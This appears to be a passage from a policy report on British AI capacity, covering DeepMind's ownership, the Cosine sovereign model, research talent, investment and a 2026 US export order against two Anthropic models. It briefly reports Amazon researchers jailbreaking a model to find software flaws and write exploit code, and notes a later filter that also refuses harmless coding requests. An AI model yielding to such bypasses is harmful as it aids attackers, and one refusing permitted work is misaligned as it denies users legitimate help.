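Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that people overstate the effect of distillation. He accepts that text from frontier models is a cheap way to give a new model basic reasoning skills, but doesn't think it is the main driver of Chinese progress. Much of that progress is certainly homegrown, and more than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin. The 6.5-month estimate is also weakly supported, because few experiments measure how much distillation helps. ChinaTalk thinks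 China gains slightly more than 6.5 months from following the United States, because followers have other advantages, such as waiting for training datasets to become cheaper and adopting methods that American companies have already proved.

A better test of how much distillation matters may come soon. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect distillers, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. If the safeguards hold and distillation matters as much as the institute estimates, the gap should widen. But developers can still see the code a model writes and the actions it takes, which are useful for training, and Anthropic expects distillers to find ways around the safeguards.

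### Counting models by country

The usual count of notable AI models, published by Stanford HAI, credits the United States with 50 in 2025, China with 30, South Korea with five, and the UK, France, Canada and Hong Kong with one each. The figures come from a database run by Epoch AI, which selects models for reasons such as setting a new record, historical importance or frequent citation. A small or specialised model can therefore count as much as a frontier one.

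Britain's total depends heavily on whether DeepMind's models are counted as British. Google released 12 notable models in 2025, and Stanford's tally by organisation includes DeepMind's work under Google. Counting all 12 as British would raise Britain's total from one to 13, putting it third, well ahead of South Korea. That is an upper limit, because other Google teams may have built some of the 12 and Britain's one model could already be among them. The American total would fall from 50 to 38 if the 12 were counted only as British, but stay the same if they were counted for both countries.

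Stanford's stated rule would seem to credit DeepMind's models to both Britain and the US, because it assigns a model to every country where at least one author's institution is based. Epoch AI's capability table lists them under both countries. One of them, Gemini 3 Pro, had the highest score in that table at the end of 2025, with 154 points against 152 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and about 145 for the best Chinese models. Britain therefore had a share in the highest-scoring model at that point if DeepMind counts as partly British, and no frontier model if it doesn't.

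Apart from DeepMind's models, the UK's notable models come largely from universities. The University of Oxford contributed to 17 notable models between 2014 and 2025, more than the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (15) or Anthropic (13). But universities can no longer afford to compete at the largest scale. In 2025, companies produced 87 notable models, while academic institutions working alone produced one.

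### Who controls Google DeepMind

Google bought DeepMind, then a London start-up, in 2014. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its research group in California, to form Google DeepMind. Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, runs the laboratory from London, but it belongs to Google's American parent company, Alphabet.

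Alphabet controls the weights of Gemini, whichever company in the group holds the legal rights, because it controls all of those companies and can move the rights between them. For a government that wants to use the model, physical possession of the weights matters more than legal rights. Google trains Gemini on its own chips in several data centres, and most of those chips are probably in the United States. If Google runs Gemini in a British data centre, a copy of the weights is in the UK, but Google still controls the encryption and the software needed to use it.

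American export law covers technology in the United States, American technology abroad and some foreign products made with it. It can also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export. An order against Google like the one Anthropic received in June 2026 could stop many of DeepMind's London researchers from using the models they are building. The US government would have a strong reason to exempt them, because a ban would damage an American company, but the British government would have no say in the decision.

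British export law also applies to DeepMind. The Export Control Act 2002 lets ministers restrict transfers of sensitive technology out of the country, which could include research done in London. But a British ban would be much weaker than an American one, because it could keep some of DeepMind's future work out of Google's models, while an American ban could cut Britain off from the finished models.

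The UK government has more power over new deals than over completed ones. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block a takeover of a British AI company or attach conditions to it, but it does not cover the earlier sale of DeepMind. Ministers could use it if Alphabet tried to sell DeepMind. The competition regulator can also set rules for Google's search business in Britain, including the AI-generated answers in its results. Those rules govern how Google treats customers and competitors, and do not give the government a right to any of its models.

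In principle, Parliament could go further and nationalise DeepMind's British company. Ministers also have emergency powers to requisition property under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. In either case, the state would gain offices, equipment, employment contracts and any intellectual property that the British company owns, but not the chips or the copies of the weights in America. Google could cut off the London office's access to its network almost at once, and the researchers could resign, so either step would probably destroy most of the laboratory's value.

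Changing employment law may be the most practical step for the UK. According to press reports in 2025, DeepMind has used contracts that bar some departing staff in Britain from joining a competitor for up to a year. Californian law generally voids such clauses. If Parliament restricted them too, a British or joint project could hire DeepMind's researchers sooner, but it would still have to offer enough pay and computing power to persuade them to leave.

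DeepMind's presence in London is still valuable to Britain. It employs many people who know how to train a frontier model, which is hard to learn from published papers. Some of them leave to start companies or join the government. DeepMind also pays British salaries and taxes and attracts researchers from abroad. Ministers can bargain with it too, and in December 2025 it agreed to give British scientists priority access to some of its scientific tools. But Google entered that partnership voluntarily, and Britain could not force it to provide priority access to Gemini in a crisis.

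### Lumen Sovereign

Cosine, a London company founded in 2023, is making the most ambitious attempt at a general-purpose model under British control. In June 2026 it announced Lumen Sovereign, which it calls Britain's first sovereign frontier model. The government's £500 million Sovereign AI programme awarded Cosine computing time for the project, and the company plans to train the model entirely on Isambard-AI, according to Tech.eu.

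Cosine says it will carry out every stage of Lumen Sovereign's training itself, including pre-training, on datasets it has built in-house. The cheaper and more usual approach is to download an open-weight model and train it further. No foreign company's licence would restrict the use of a model built from scratch, and the model would not inherit flaws or hidden behaviour from someone else's weights. Customers could also run Lumen Sovereign on their own computers, so their data would stay inside the organisation and a foreign government could not switch the model off remotely.

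The companies that have signed up to help design Cosine's sovereign AI model include BT, Lloyds, NatWest, the London Stock Exchange Group, PwC, BAE Systems and Babcock, as well as the British arms of France's Thales, Italy's Leonardo and Spain's Telefónica. *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* (Constantin, 2026) also lists HSBC. The companies will help decide what the model is for and which security and governance standards it must meet. The planned uses are mostly sensitive office work, such as investigating money-laundering alerts, reviewing legal documents, coordinating clinical trials and testing computer systems for weaknesses.

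These companies have signed memoranda of understanding, which usually don't commit anyone to buy. Still, the list is encouraging because a publicly supported model needs users as well as funding, and banks and defence companies have good reasons to avoid foreign services.

Cosine aimed to have the model ready for deployment by the end of 2026. Tech.eu's account of the launch gives no parameter count, training compute or test results, and doesn't explain how a small company assembled the trillions of words that pre-training normally requires. Cosine has built coding agents before, but it made an early one, Genie, by further training OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is a different and easier job than pre-training a large model from scratch.

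The size of Isambard-AI sets an upper limit on what Cosine can do. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and the 25% efficiency assumed earlier.

| Model | First released or announced | Training compute (operations) | Time on all of Isambard-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 30 days |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 37 days |
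| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 6 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 19 months |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 12 years |

Epoch AI labels its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative. With a quarter of the machine, Cosine could complete a smaller run, the size of DeepSeek-V3's, in about four months, which would fit between June and December. Such a run could produce a useful model, because better methods now achieve much more with the same compute than was possible in 2023. Kimi K2 Thinking used about a fifth of the compute of the first version of GPT-4 and scored 145 on the Epoch index, compared with GPT-4's 126.

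Matching Kimi K2 Thinking would be a remarkable achievement for a company of Cosine's size. But American models reached Kimi's score in spring 2025, so an equally capable model at the end of 2026 would be about 20 months behind them. Cosine's description of its model as "frontier" is therefore hard to justify with the compute available. "Sovereign" is easier to justify, because a model with British-held weights that runs on a customer's own machines removes a real dependency, even though the chips are American. For a narrow job such as checking money-laundering alerts, good data from the banks may matter more than general ability.

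### Other British developers

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go, has left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. The company wants to build systems that learn mainly from their own experience through reinforcement learning and rely much less on human writing. This research may not produce a competitive general-purpose model, but the expertise is close to what frontier developers now need. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pre-training's share of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute will have fallen from 67% in early 2024 to 7% by late 2026 as post-training expanded.

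Most other well-known British AI companies work in narrower fields. Wayve, in London, trains neural networks to drive cars using data from cameras and other sensors. Its engineers have experience processing huge amounts of video, training on large groups of chips and testing models in simulation before deployment. This experience would be useful in a frontier project, particularly for models that work with images or control robots. Wayve has much less reason to train models to write, program and carry out long office tasks, as general-purpose models must.

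Biology is probably Britain's strongest specialised AI field. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. Isomorphic Labs grew out of that work and uses AI to design drugs. Like DeepMind, it belongs to Alphabet. Latent Labs, founded by a former member of the AlphaFold team, is independent. Researchers in this field know how to design models and check predictions against experiments, but AlphaFold needed only a tiny fraction of the compute of a frontier language model. Their knowledge would be most useful after a general model had been built, for making it better at science.

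Speech companies are closer to general-purpose AI because many leading models now process and produce speech. Speechmatics, in Cambridge, turns speech into text in dozens of languages. ElevenLabs, which has large operations in London but an American parent company, generates realistic voices. Both have experience collecting multilingual data and serving customers quickly and cheaply. A joint project could buy a voice component from them instead of building its own.

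None of these specialised companies has had to keep a training run going for months on tens of thousands of chips, work out what went wrong when it failed, and turn the result into a reliable general assistant. Most people in Britain who have done that work are current or former employees of Google DeepMind. A joint frontier project could recruit useful specialists from Wayve or Speechmatics, but it would need experienced people from DeepMind or a foreign frontier developer to lead the training.

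## Researchers and investment

Britain has about a sixth as many leading AI researchers as the United States, but its AI companies raise about a thirty-sixth as much money. A joint frontier project would draw on these researchers but would compete for them with American companies that pay far more.

### How many researchers Britain has

Stanford HAI counts AI talent using data from Zeki, a company that identifies people by their work, such as research papers, datasets and new models. In 2025 the UK had 34,370 top AI authors and inventors, or 6.6% of the total for the 21 countries compared. The United States had 220,520, India 50,460 and Germany 48,520. The dataset leaves out China, so the UK's share of the world total must be lower.

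Britain is in the middle of the table relative to population, with about 50 of these people per 100,000 inhabitants. That is fewer than the United States (65), Canada (76) and Switzerland (110), but well ahead of France (27). Just over half of those in Britain hold a PhD, the highest share of any country covered.

The count of 34,000 includes many people who could not lead the training of a large model. Britain does less well on research citations, a narrower measure. British institutions contributed to nine of the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2024, compared with 46 for American institutions, 41 for Chinese and 14 for Australian. But the companies that build frontier models now publish little about how they do it, so citations miss much of the expertise a joint project would need.

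Pooling researchers with other countries would give Britain a larger workforce to draw on. Britain, France, Germany and Canada together have about 133,000 people in the Zeki data, or 60% of the American total.

Britain also gained slightly more researchers than it lost in 2025, with a net inflow averaging 5.2 people a month, or about 62 over the year. That was the second highest in the comparison, after the United States with about 312. Canada had a net loss of about 85 and India of about 200. These numbers are tiny compared with the total number of researchers, and a net gain can hide a loss of quality. If ten people who have run large training jobs leave for California and fifteen new graduates arrive, the net figure is a gain of five. The statistics also don't show where researchers trained at British universities end up.

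The figures also leave out moves within Britain. A scientist who leaves Oxford for Google DeepMind stays in the country but starts working for an American company. OpenAI and Anthropic are hiring from the same pool, and both were expanding in the UK in June 2026, according to *Chancellor Rachel Reeves speech at the AI Adoption Summit*. A British project could therefore hire fewer than 34,370 researchers without outbidding one of these companies. Stanford's figures don't show how many fewer, because they don't count the London staff of American laboratories separately.

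Outbidding frontier AI developers for researchers would be expensive. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's managers disputed his account, and only a handful of people could expect such an offer. Most researchers at frontier developers earn far less, but much of their pay comes as shares in companies that have grown very fast. A public project could match their salaries more easily than their shares.

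### Would leading researchers come home?

Abecassis and colleagues report that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers either come from countries other than the United States and China or work in them now. They argue that middle powers could "call home" a large proportion of these researchers, perhaps most of them.

The figure comes from Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work where researchers can create profiles and label their own fields. The memo's count is based on the biographies of the 100 most-cited people with the label "machine learning" on 25 October 2025. Researchers counted towards the 87 if they worked at an institution outside the United States and China or came from a country other than those two.

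The word "or" makes the number much less informative than it sounds. A French researcher who has spent twenty years in California counts, and so does an American who teaches in Toronto. The count excludes only Americans and Chinese who work in one of those two countries. The total would be 87 whether eight or eighty of them lived in California, and the memo doesn't give the split. The same method would also inflate the US total, because anyone born abroad who works there would count for both sides.

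The sample leaves out researchers who have no profile or chose a different label. Citations build up over a career, so ranking by total citations favours professors who wrote influential papers ten years ago over engineers who keep today's training runs going. DeepMind's London staff count as working outside the United States, although their employer is American.

Even a perfect count of researchers' countries of origin would be weak evidence of who is willing to move. People who emigrated for a job often have families, mortgages and unvested shares where they now live. Patriotism might also draw a British researcher in San Francisco to a project in London, but it would not draw an Indian or Israeli colleague there. A survey asking these 100 people what salary, computing power and location would persuade them to move would be much better evidence.

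The memo makes its claim conditional on offering researchers substantial salaries, frontier-scale computing power and an inspiring purpose, and it expects some to prefer a project that is open and publicly accountable. Recent migration figures give this argument limited support. America's net inflow of researchers fell from a monthly average of about 325 at its 2022 peak to 26 in 2025, but the country still gains more researchers than it loses. Middle powers may find it easier to keep researchers than to bring back those who have left.

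### Visas, recruitment and contracts

Britain charges foreign researchers a lot before they arrive. At 2025 rates, a five-year Global Talent visa, the main route for leading scientists, cost £5,941, made up of £766 in application fees and a health charge of £1,035 a year. Bringing a partner and two children would have roughly quadrupled the bill, since each person pays separately, although the rate for children is lower. A wealthy company can easily pay this, but a university or start-up may not be able to.

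Companies that receive investment from the government's Sovereign AI fund now get visa decisions within one working day and ten free visas for research staff, according to the science department (DSIT) press release *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*. With eight such companies, that would be 80 free visas, more than Britain's net gain of top AI researchers in 2025.

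John Healey, who succeeded Reeves as chancellor, made broader changes in the Budget of 28 October 2026. According to Legal 500's *Budget 2026* (2026), more research-intensive companies will be able to sponsor scientists for Global Talent visas, and graduates of the world's top 150 institutions will qualify for the High Potential Individual visa, which doesn't require a job offer. From 2027, skilled workers who lose their jobs will have up to six months to find another before they must leave. This could matter to people joining start-ups, because start-ups often fail.

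The Budget will also cut the minimum salaries that employers must pay sponsored workers. Employers must currently pay £41,700 or the median wage for the occupation, whichever is higher. The occupational minimum will fall from the median to the 25th percentile in spring 2027, according to Vanessa Ganguin Immigration Law's *Autumn Budget 2026 UK Immigration Measures Affecting Employers* (2026). This will help companies hire junior engineers, especially outside London, but it makes no difference to people who can train frontier models, because they would earn several times the minimum.

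Direct recruitment schemes are small. The £54 million Global Talent Fund, announced in 2025, aims to bring 60 to 80 researchers and team members to Britain over five years, in AI and several other fields. That is £135,000 to £180,000 per person per year, including research costs. This is generous by the standards of a British university, but a frontier developer could spend £54 million on a single researcher. Training takes longer to have an effect. The Budget provides £18 million for an academy that will teach advanced chip design, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), and £25 million for doctorates that prepare researchers to start companies. Most students who begin a PhD in 2027 will finish after 2030.

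Reforming employment contracts could produce results sooner. The Budget included reforms to non-compete clauses, which stop staff from joining a rival. Jonno Evans, a partner at the investment firm IQ Capital, expects the reforms to make it easier for people to change companies or start new ones, according to Entrepreneur United Kingdom's *Budget puts tech ambition to the test*. This change is the most relevant to a project that hopes to hire from DeepMind, but it would help every employer in London equally, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

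Healey also made shares a more attractive form of pay. *UK Autumn Budget 2026* (Amdor, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reports that under one tax-favoured scheme, the limit on options per employee will rise to £120,000, and employees will have up to 15 years to use them. Eligible staff will also be able to receive the full amount under a second scheme. British start-ups can therefore offer researchers a better deal than before. A joint project run by governments would have no shares to give unless its members set it up as a company.

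### Private investment

American AI companies raised $286 billion of private investment in 2025, and Chinese ones raised $12.4 billion, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*. *From investment to sovereignty* (2026), the strategy of the government's Sovereign AI fund, puts British AI venture funding at $7.9 billion, double the previous year's total. The British figure comes from a different source and may not cover exactly the same kinds of deal, but differences in definition can't explain why the American total is 36 times as large.

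Investment per researcher is also much lower in Britain, at about $230,000 for each top AI author or inventor, compared with about $1.3 million in the United States. A few enormous deals raise the American figure. OpenAI alone agreed a $40 billion funding round in March 2025, five times what all British AI start-ups raised that year. Those deals are still the relevant comparison for a frontier project, because they pay for training runs that Britain cannot afford.

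China raised only 1.6 times as much as Britain, but the Chinese figure understates the country's AI spending. It excludes much of the money that the state directs into AI through government-backed funds, as well as what large companies such as Alibaba spend from their own profits. Britain has no technology company of that size under its own control.

Spending from profits also makes the American lead larger than the investment figures suggest. The four largest hyperscalers, all American, were expected to invest $700 billion (roughly £520 billion) in buildings and equipment in 2026. That is about twice what all British businesses together invest in a year, which is something like £250 billion to £300 billion.

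UK AI start-ups raised £6 billion in 2025 and more than half that amount in the first three months of 2026, according to government figures reported by Computer Weekly (2026). If they kept up that pace, they would raise more than £12 billion over the year. Much of this money comes from abroad, which helps the companies but gives foreign investors a say in where the companies grow and who eventually buys them.

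### The Sovereign AI fund

The government's main response is Sovereign AI, a state-owned venture fund that began operating on 16 April 2026 with £500 million. It invests in young British AI companies on commercial terms, alongside private investors, and offers them help that only a government can give. By December, the fund put its size at more than £600 million.

The increase comes from another £140 million in the October Budget, not all of which is for buying shares. The Treasury lists £60 million for investment in companies and £60 million for the fund's procurement scheme. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) puts the procurement money at £80 million, which would account for the full £140 million. It also calls the total for Sovereign AI modest by global standards. At the rate Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, £600 million would have lasted about a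 week.

Each investment is normally between £1 million and £10 million. Companies can also apply for up to a million chip-hours on the public supercomputers. That is equivalent to using all of Isambard-AI for a little over seven days, and would cost $1.5 million to $3 million to rent commercially at the prices assumed earlier. It is enough for serious experiments or a small specialised model. DeepSeek reports that training its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours, nearly three times the maximum award.

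According to Computer Weekly's *Sovereign AI fund supports Hassabis startup, Isomorphic*, the fund also makes grants of £1 million to £9 million for assets that many companies could use, such as datasets and automated laboratories, and universities can apply too. A separate £100 million scheme, launched in August, pays companies to solve problems for the health service and other public bodies. Small companies often lose public contracts because they lack the cash reserves or track record that officials ask for. Under the scheme, winners can be paid in advance and keep the intellectual property, according to HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026). For a young company, such a contract may be worth more than an investment of the same size, because it brings a customer and does not dilute the founders' shares.

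By late November the fund had bought shares in at least eight companies. The first was Callosum, which works on AI infrastructure, followed by David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence and the drug-design company Isomorphic Labs. Later investments include two chip designers, OLIX and Fractile, as well as Potential Sciences, which simulates chemistry, and Agon, which builds virtual battlefields for testing military AI. Six more companies received computing time at the launch: Prima Mente, Cosine, Cursive, Doubleword, Twig Bio and Odyssey, according to Verdict's *UK announces Sovereign AI fund to fast-track domestic AI startups*. Only a few of these companies are trying to build general-purpose models, and Cosine alone has promised a frontier model.

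Computer Weekly's *Government funds self-learning AI company* (2026) reports that the government won't disclose how much it has put into each company, but published valuations indicate how large its stakes could be. Agon raised $70 million at a valuation of $450 million, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026). If the fund kept to its £10 million ceiling, it owns at most 3% of Agon. Fractile raised more than £500 million in November at a valuation above £5 billion, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). At that valuation, £10 million would buy less than 0.2% of the company.

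Stakes that small can't stop a sale or a move abroad. The fund has agreed rights of first refusal with some of the companies that received computing time, which give it an option to invest later but no control over them. It also defines a British company loosely. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* (2026) describes the companies as anchored in the UK because their founders, leadership, headquarters or a large share of their staff are there. These criteria don't include ownership, and Isomorphic Labs belongs to Alphabet. The fund keeps jobs and skills in Britain, at least for a while, but it doesn't secure British control of the technology.

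The fund's strategy is to seek a "sovereign edge" rather than self-sufficiency, by concentrating on fields where British companies could become hard to replace, such as efficient computing and AI for medicine. The fund was never meant to pay for a frontier model, and its plans for general-purpose models favour new methods that don't need a hyperscaler's budget. If one of those methods works, Britain would have something valuable to bring to a joint project. But most early-stage investments fail, and the fund has been running for less than eight months.

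### Why growing companies sell or list abroad

The fund's strategy names DeepMind and the chip designer Arm as British success stories, and both have foreign owners. The Japanese group SoftBank bought Arm in 2016 and listed it in New York in 2023. City AM's *UK launches £500m Sovereign AI fund as Kendall backs ‘British winners’* reports that policymakers worry that promising companies sell early or move abroad because they can't find enough funding and customers at home.

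Britain has plenty of money for young companies but too little for those that later need hundreds of millions of pounds to build products and sell them worldwide. Few British venture funds are large enough to lead a funding round of that size, partly because British pension schemes have put little money into them. The schemes compete on low fees and prefer shares they can sell quickly, whereas venture investments cost more to manage and may take ten years to pay off. Growing companies therefore turn to American investors. Fractile's backers, for example, include Alphabet's growth fund, CapitalG, and the American venture firms Lightspeed and Redpoint.

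Venture investors eventually want their money back, which usually means selling the company or listing it on a stock exchange. The buyers with the most cash are American technology companies. New York also has more investors who specialise in technology and are willing to pay for future growth, so a company may fetch a higher price there than in London. A founder who turned down the better offer would be asking investors and staff to give up money to keep the company British.

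Ministers have tried to get pension schemes to invest more. In May 2025, 17 large providers signed the Mansion House Accord, a voluntary pledge to put at least 10% of their main default funds into private assets by 2030, half of it in the UK. The government expected this to bring Britain about £25 billion. But private assets include property, roads and power lines, so only part of the money will reach technology companies, and a smaller part will reach AI. Even the full £25 billion, spread over five years, would be about $7 billion a year, less than British AI start-ups already raise.

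State investors can act faster. The October Budget gave the British Business Bank another £5 billion of financial capacity, including £1.4 billion for funds that buy shares in fast-growing companies and £450 million for loans to such companies, according to Legal 500's *UK Budget 2026* (2026). Loans let a company grow without selling more shares, but a business with little revenue may struggle to repay them. The bank invested alongside Sovereign AI in Ineffable Intelligence and Fractile. It can therefore keep backing a company in much larger funding rounds than Sovereign AI's £10 million ceiling allows, but it serves every industry and has to earn a return.

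The Budget also gave founders a reason to stay. From April 2027, those who qualify will pay 10% tax on up to £10 million of lifetime gains from selling their shares, instead of the main rate of 24%, saving them up to £1.4 million. BCLP's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) sets out the conditions. Founders must have held 25% of the company from the start, kept their shares for at least five years and been UK tax residents for five full tax years before the sale. The company must also have a substantial presence in Britain and meet tests of growth or research spending. A researcher who returned from California in April 2027 to start a company couldn't benefit until 2032, and five founders with equal shares wouldn't qualify. The relief doesn't require founders to sell to a British buyer.

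## Access to American models and the AI Security Institute

British companies and public bodies can rent frontier models from American developers for far less than it would cost to build their own. But rented models run on the developers' computers and are subject to American law, which the US government used in June 2026 to cut off access to two of Anthropic's newest models. Three months later, the US government asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold unreleased models from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards.

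### The export order of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Fable, the public version, has safeguards that block most requests to do this. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations that use it to protect computer systems. US officials feared that outsiders could bypass Fable's safeguards ("jailbreak" it) and gain the abilities of Mythos.

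Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the matter to senior officials, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*.

At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals from both models, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. According to Key's *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, the company had 90 minutes to respond. Anthropic switched off both models for every customer, Americans included, and left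 its older models running.

Anthropic thought the order was a mistake. When it tested other models, several weaker ones, including Kimi K2.7 from China, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that result, but anyone could repeat the comparison because the other models were still on sale.

Britain got no exemption, though press reports said Keir Starmer, then prime minister, spent the weekend seeking one. A source close to President Trump told the Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one. An American official told the New York Post that exempting even a G7 ally would be "completely illogical", according to *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* (2026). vc.ru's *Премьер-министр Великобритании запросил у США доступ к Claude Mythos и Fable* (2026) reports that Starmer's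 spokesperson told Politico that Britain had made no such request. The accounts of a request rely on unnamed sources, but two newspapers published them separately, and a government has good reason to deny a request that failed.

An exemption might not have helped much at first, because Anthropic could not check nationality and so could not have picked out British users. American officials expected any relaxation to apply to the whole world at once, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*, and that is roughly what happened. At the G7 summit in France that week, leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let allied countries or companies use the most advanced American models. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* describes the idea as a direct reaction to the order.

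On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos, first for a selected group of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also refuses harmless coding requests more often.

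As conditions for lifting the restrictions, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with US officials on rules for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. The Commerce Department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these promises or if circumstances change. Anthropic also offered American officials earlier access to its most capable future models, a share of its computing power for testing, and staff to work alongside them. Britain regained access to Fable but received no promise about the next model.

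Reports differ on how much the suspension hurt British users. The Next Web wrote that hospitals, financial firms and researchers suddenly lost tools they had built into their work. Key judged the disruption minimal because Fable had been on sale for only a few days. Her view is more plausible, since few hospitals could have adopted a new model between Tuesday and Friday. An order against a model that had been in use for a year would do much more damage.

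### The legal instrument

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that a company now needs a licence to export a particular item. The department sends such letters fairly often to chip companies, usually to stop sales to particular Chinese customers. This one covered every foreign national anywhere in the world, and no earlier letter had been nearly as broad, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The letter also applied to transfers inside the United States, and a breach carried financial and civil penalties, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026).

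The legal basis was weak. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examined the provisions the letter cited. One concerns military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The letter did not explain how that rule could justify a ban on users from Britain or Canada. Another provision fits better because it allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, but the department still had to show that using a model over the internet counts as exporting it.

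The rule counts releasing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export. An engineer who hands over a model's weights has clearly released something, but a Fable user only sends questions and gets answers, without seeing the weights or source code. The Commerce Department has classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules. According to a Harvard Law Review essay, the department will probably argue that access amounts to release because a foreign company could use the answers for distillation. The essay draws a close parallel with ordinary software, in which a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, but giving a foreigner that version does not count as an export.

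The US government could try other routes. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that a model's individual answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to make something already on the control list. The US Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services under a different statute, but that statute exempts "informational materials", which may include a model's answers.

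A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the government lifted it. Even a strong case would have done little to help British users during those weeks, because a developer that receives such a letter on a Friday evening will normally comply before contesting it. Congress could also change the law if the government lost.

### Why a ban on foreigners was hard to apply

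Developers usually know where a customer pays from and roughly where a request comes from, but they seldom know a user's citizenship. Many requests are sent automatically by a company's software, which may be acting for staff and customers in a dozen countries. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for affected businesses, warns that a ban of this kind applies to internal tools, AI agents and anything else that passes data to the model. An American company could break the rules by letting an Indian contractor use a program that calls Fable in the background.

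Blocking a country would be much easier. Some AI providers already publish lists of the regions they serve and can change them during a contract, according to Solicitors Journal (2026). An order to stop serving Britain would require little new technology. Individuals could disguise their location, but a large bank or a hospital would be unlikely to risk it.

Models with a restricted release are even easier to withhold from foreigners, because the developer approves each customer. For several days at the end of June, Mythos was available only to American organisations, while Fable remained unavailable to everyone. The most sensitive models, which would be the most useful for defending British computer networks, are therefore the easiest for the US government to withhold from Britain alone.

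Controls on access to American frontier models would probably be harder to get around than the US export controls of the 1990s on strong encryption software. Those controls became pointless once copies of the software spread around the world, but a frontier model usually stays in its developer's data centres, so there are no copies to spread. Open models may still weaken controls on frontier models by offering similar abilities some months later, according to Solicitors Journal.

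### What losing access would cost

In August 2026 the British government began an urgent assessment of how losing access to new American models from Anthropic and OpenAI would affect the economy, according to a Financial Times report cited by the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg. Ministers asked the business department to estimate the economic damage. Officials also wanted to know how the loss would affect the country's cybersecurity, and expected to finish the assessment within weeks. A government source told the newspaper that even a few weeks without a new model would hurt the economy, because businesses start looking for uses as soon as one appears.

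The cost of losing access to an American model depends mostly on how much better it is than the best one still available, and on how long the loss lasts. British output is roughly £3 trillion a year. If a new model would have raised that by, for illustration, 0.1%, going without it would cost about £170 million over three weeks and about £3 billion over a full year. A short gap at launch should cost less than this, because a model's benefits take time to build up. In June, British users still had Anthropic's older models and those of its competitors. Losing every American model would be far worse, because the best substitutes would be Chinese open-weight models some months behind, and British companies would have to find chips to run them.

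Customers would bear most of the loss. Standard contracts usually let an AI provider suspend its service when the law requires it. They often treat a government order as an event beyond the provider's control, so the provider need not supply the model but the customer must still pay. Large customers can negotiate better terms, such as a lower fee if they have to fall back on a weaker model, but no contract can make a provider break American law.

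Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found the June episode somewhat encouraging. According to Fakti.bg, he reasoned that Anthropic could not block only foreign users and had to withdraw Fable from the market entirely. An American government that cut off its allies would therefore hurt American businesses too, which should make it hesitate. Martin also warned that the United States could use its control over access as leverage.

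His argument holds only for models on general sale and for bans based on nationality. Companies can also learn to check nationality, as banks already do for some customers, and since June they have had a reason to build the systems. The episode is also uncertain evidence of American intentions. According to City AM, officials had wanted Anthropic to withdraw the models completely and had not set out to punish Britain or Europe. If so, they intended to cut off Americans too, and we can infer little about whether having to do so would deter a government whose real target was foreign users.

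### What the AI Security Institute does

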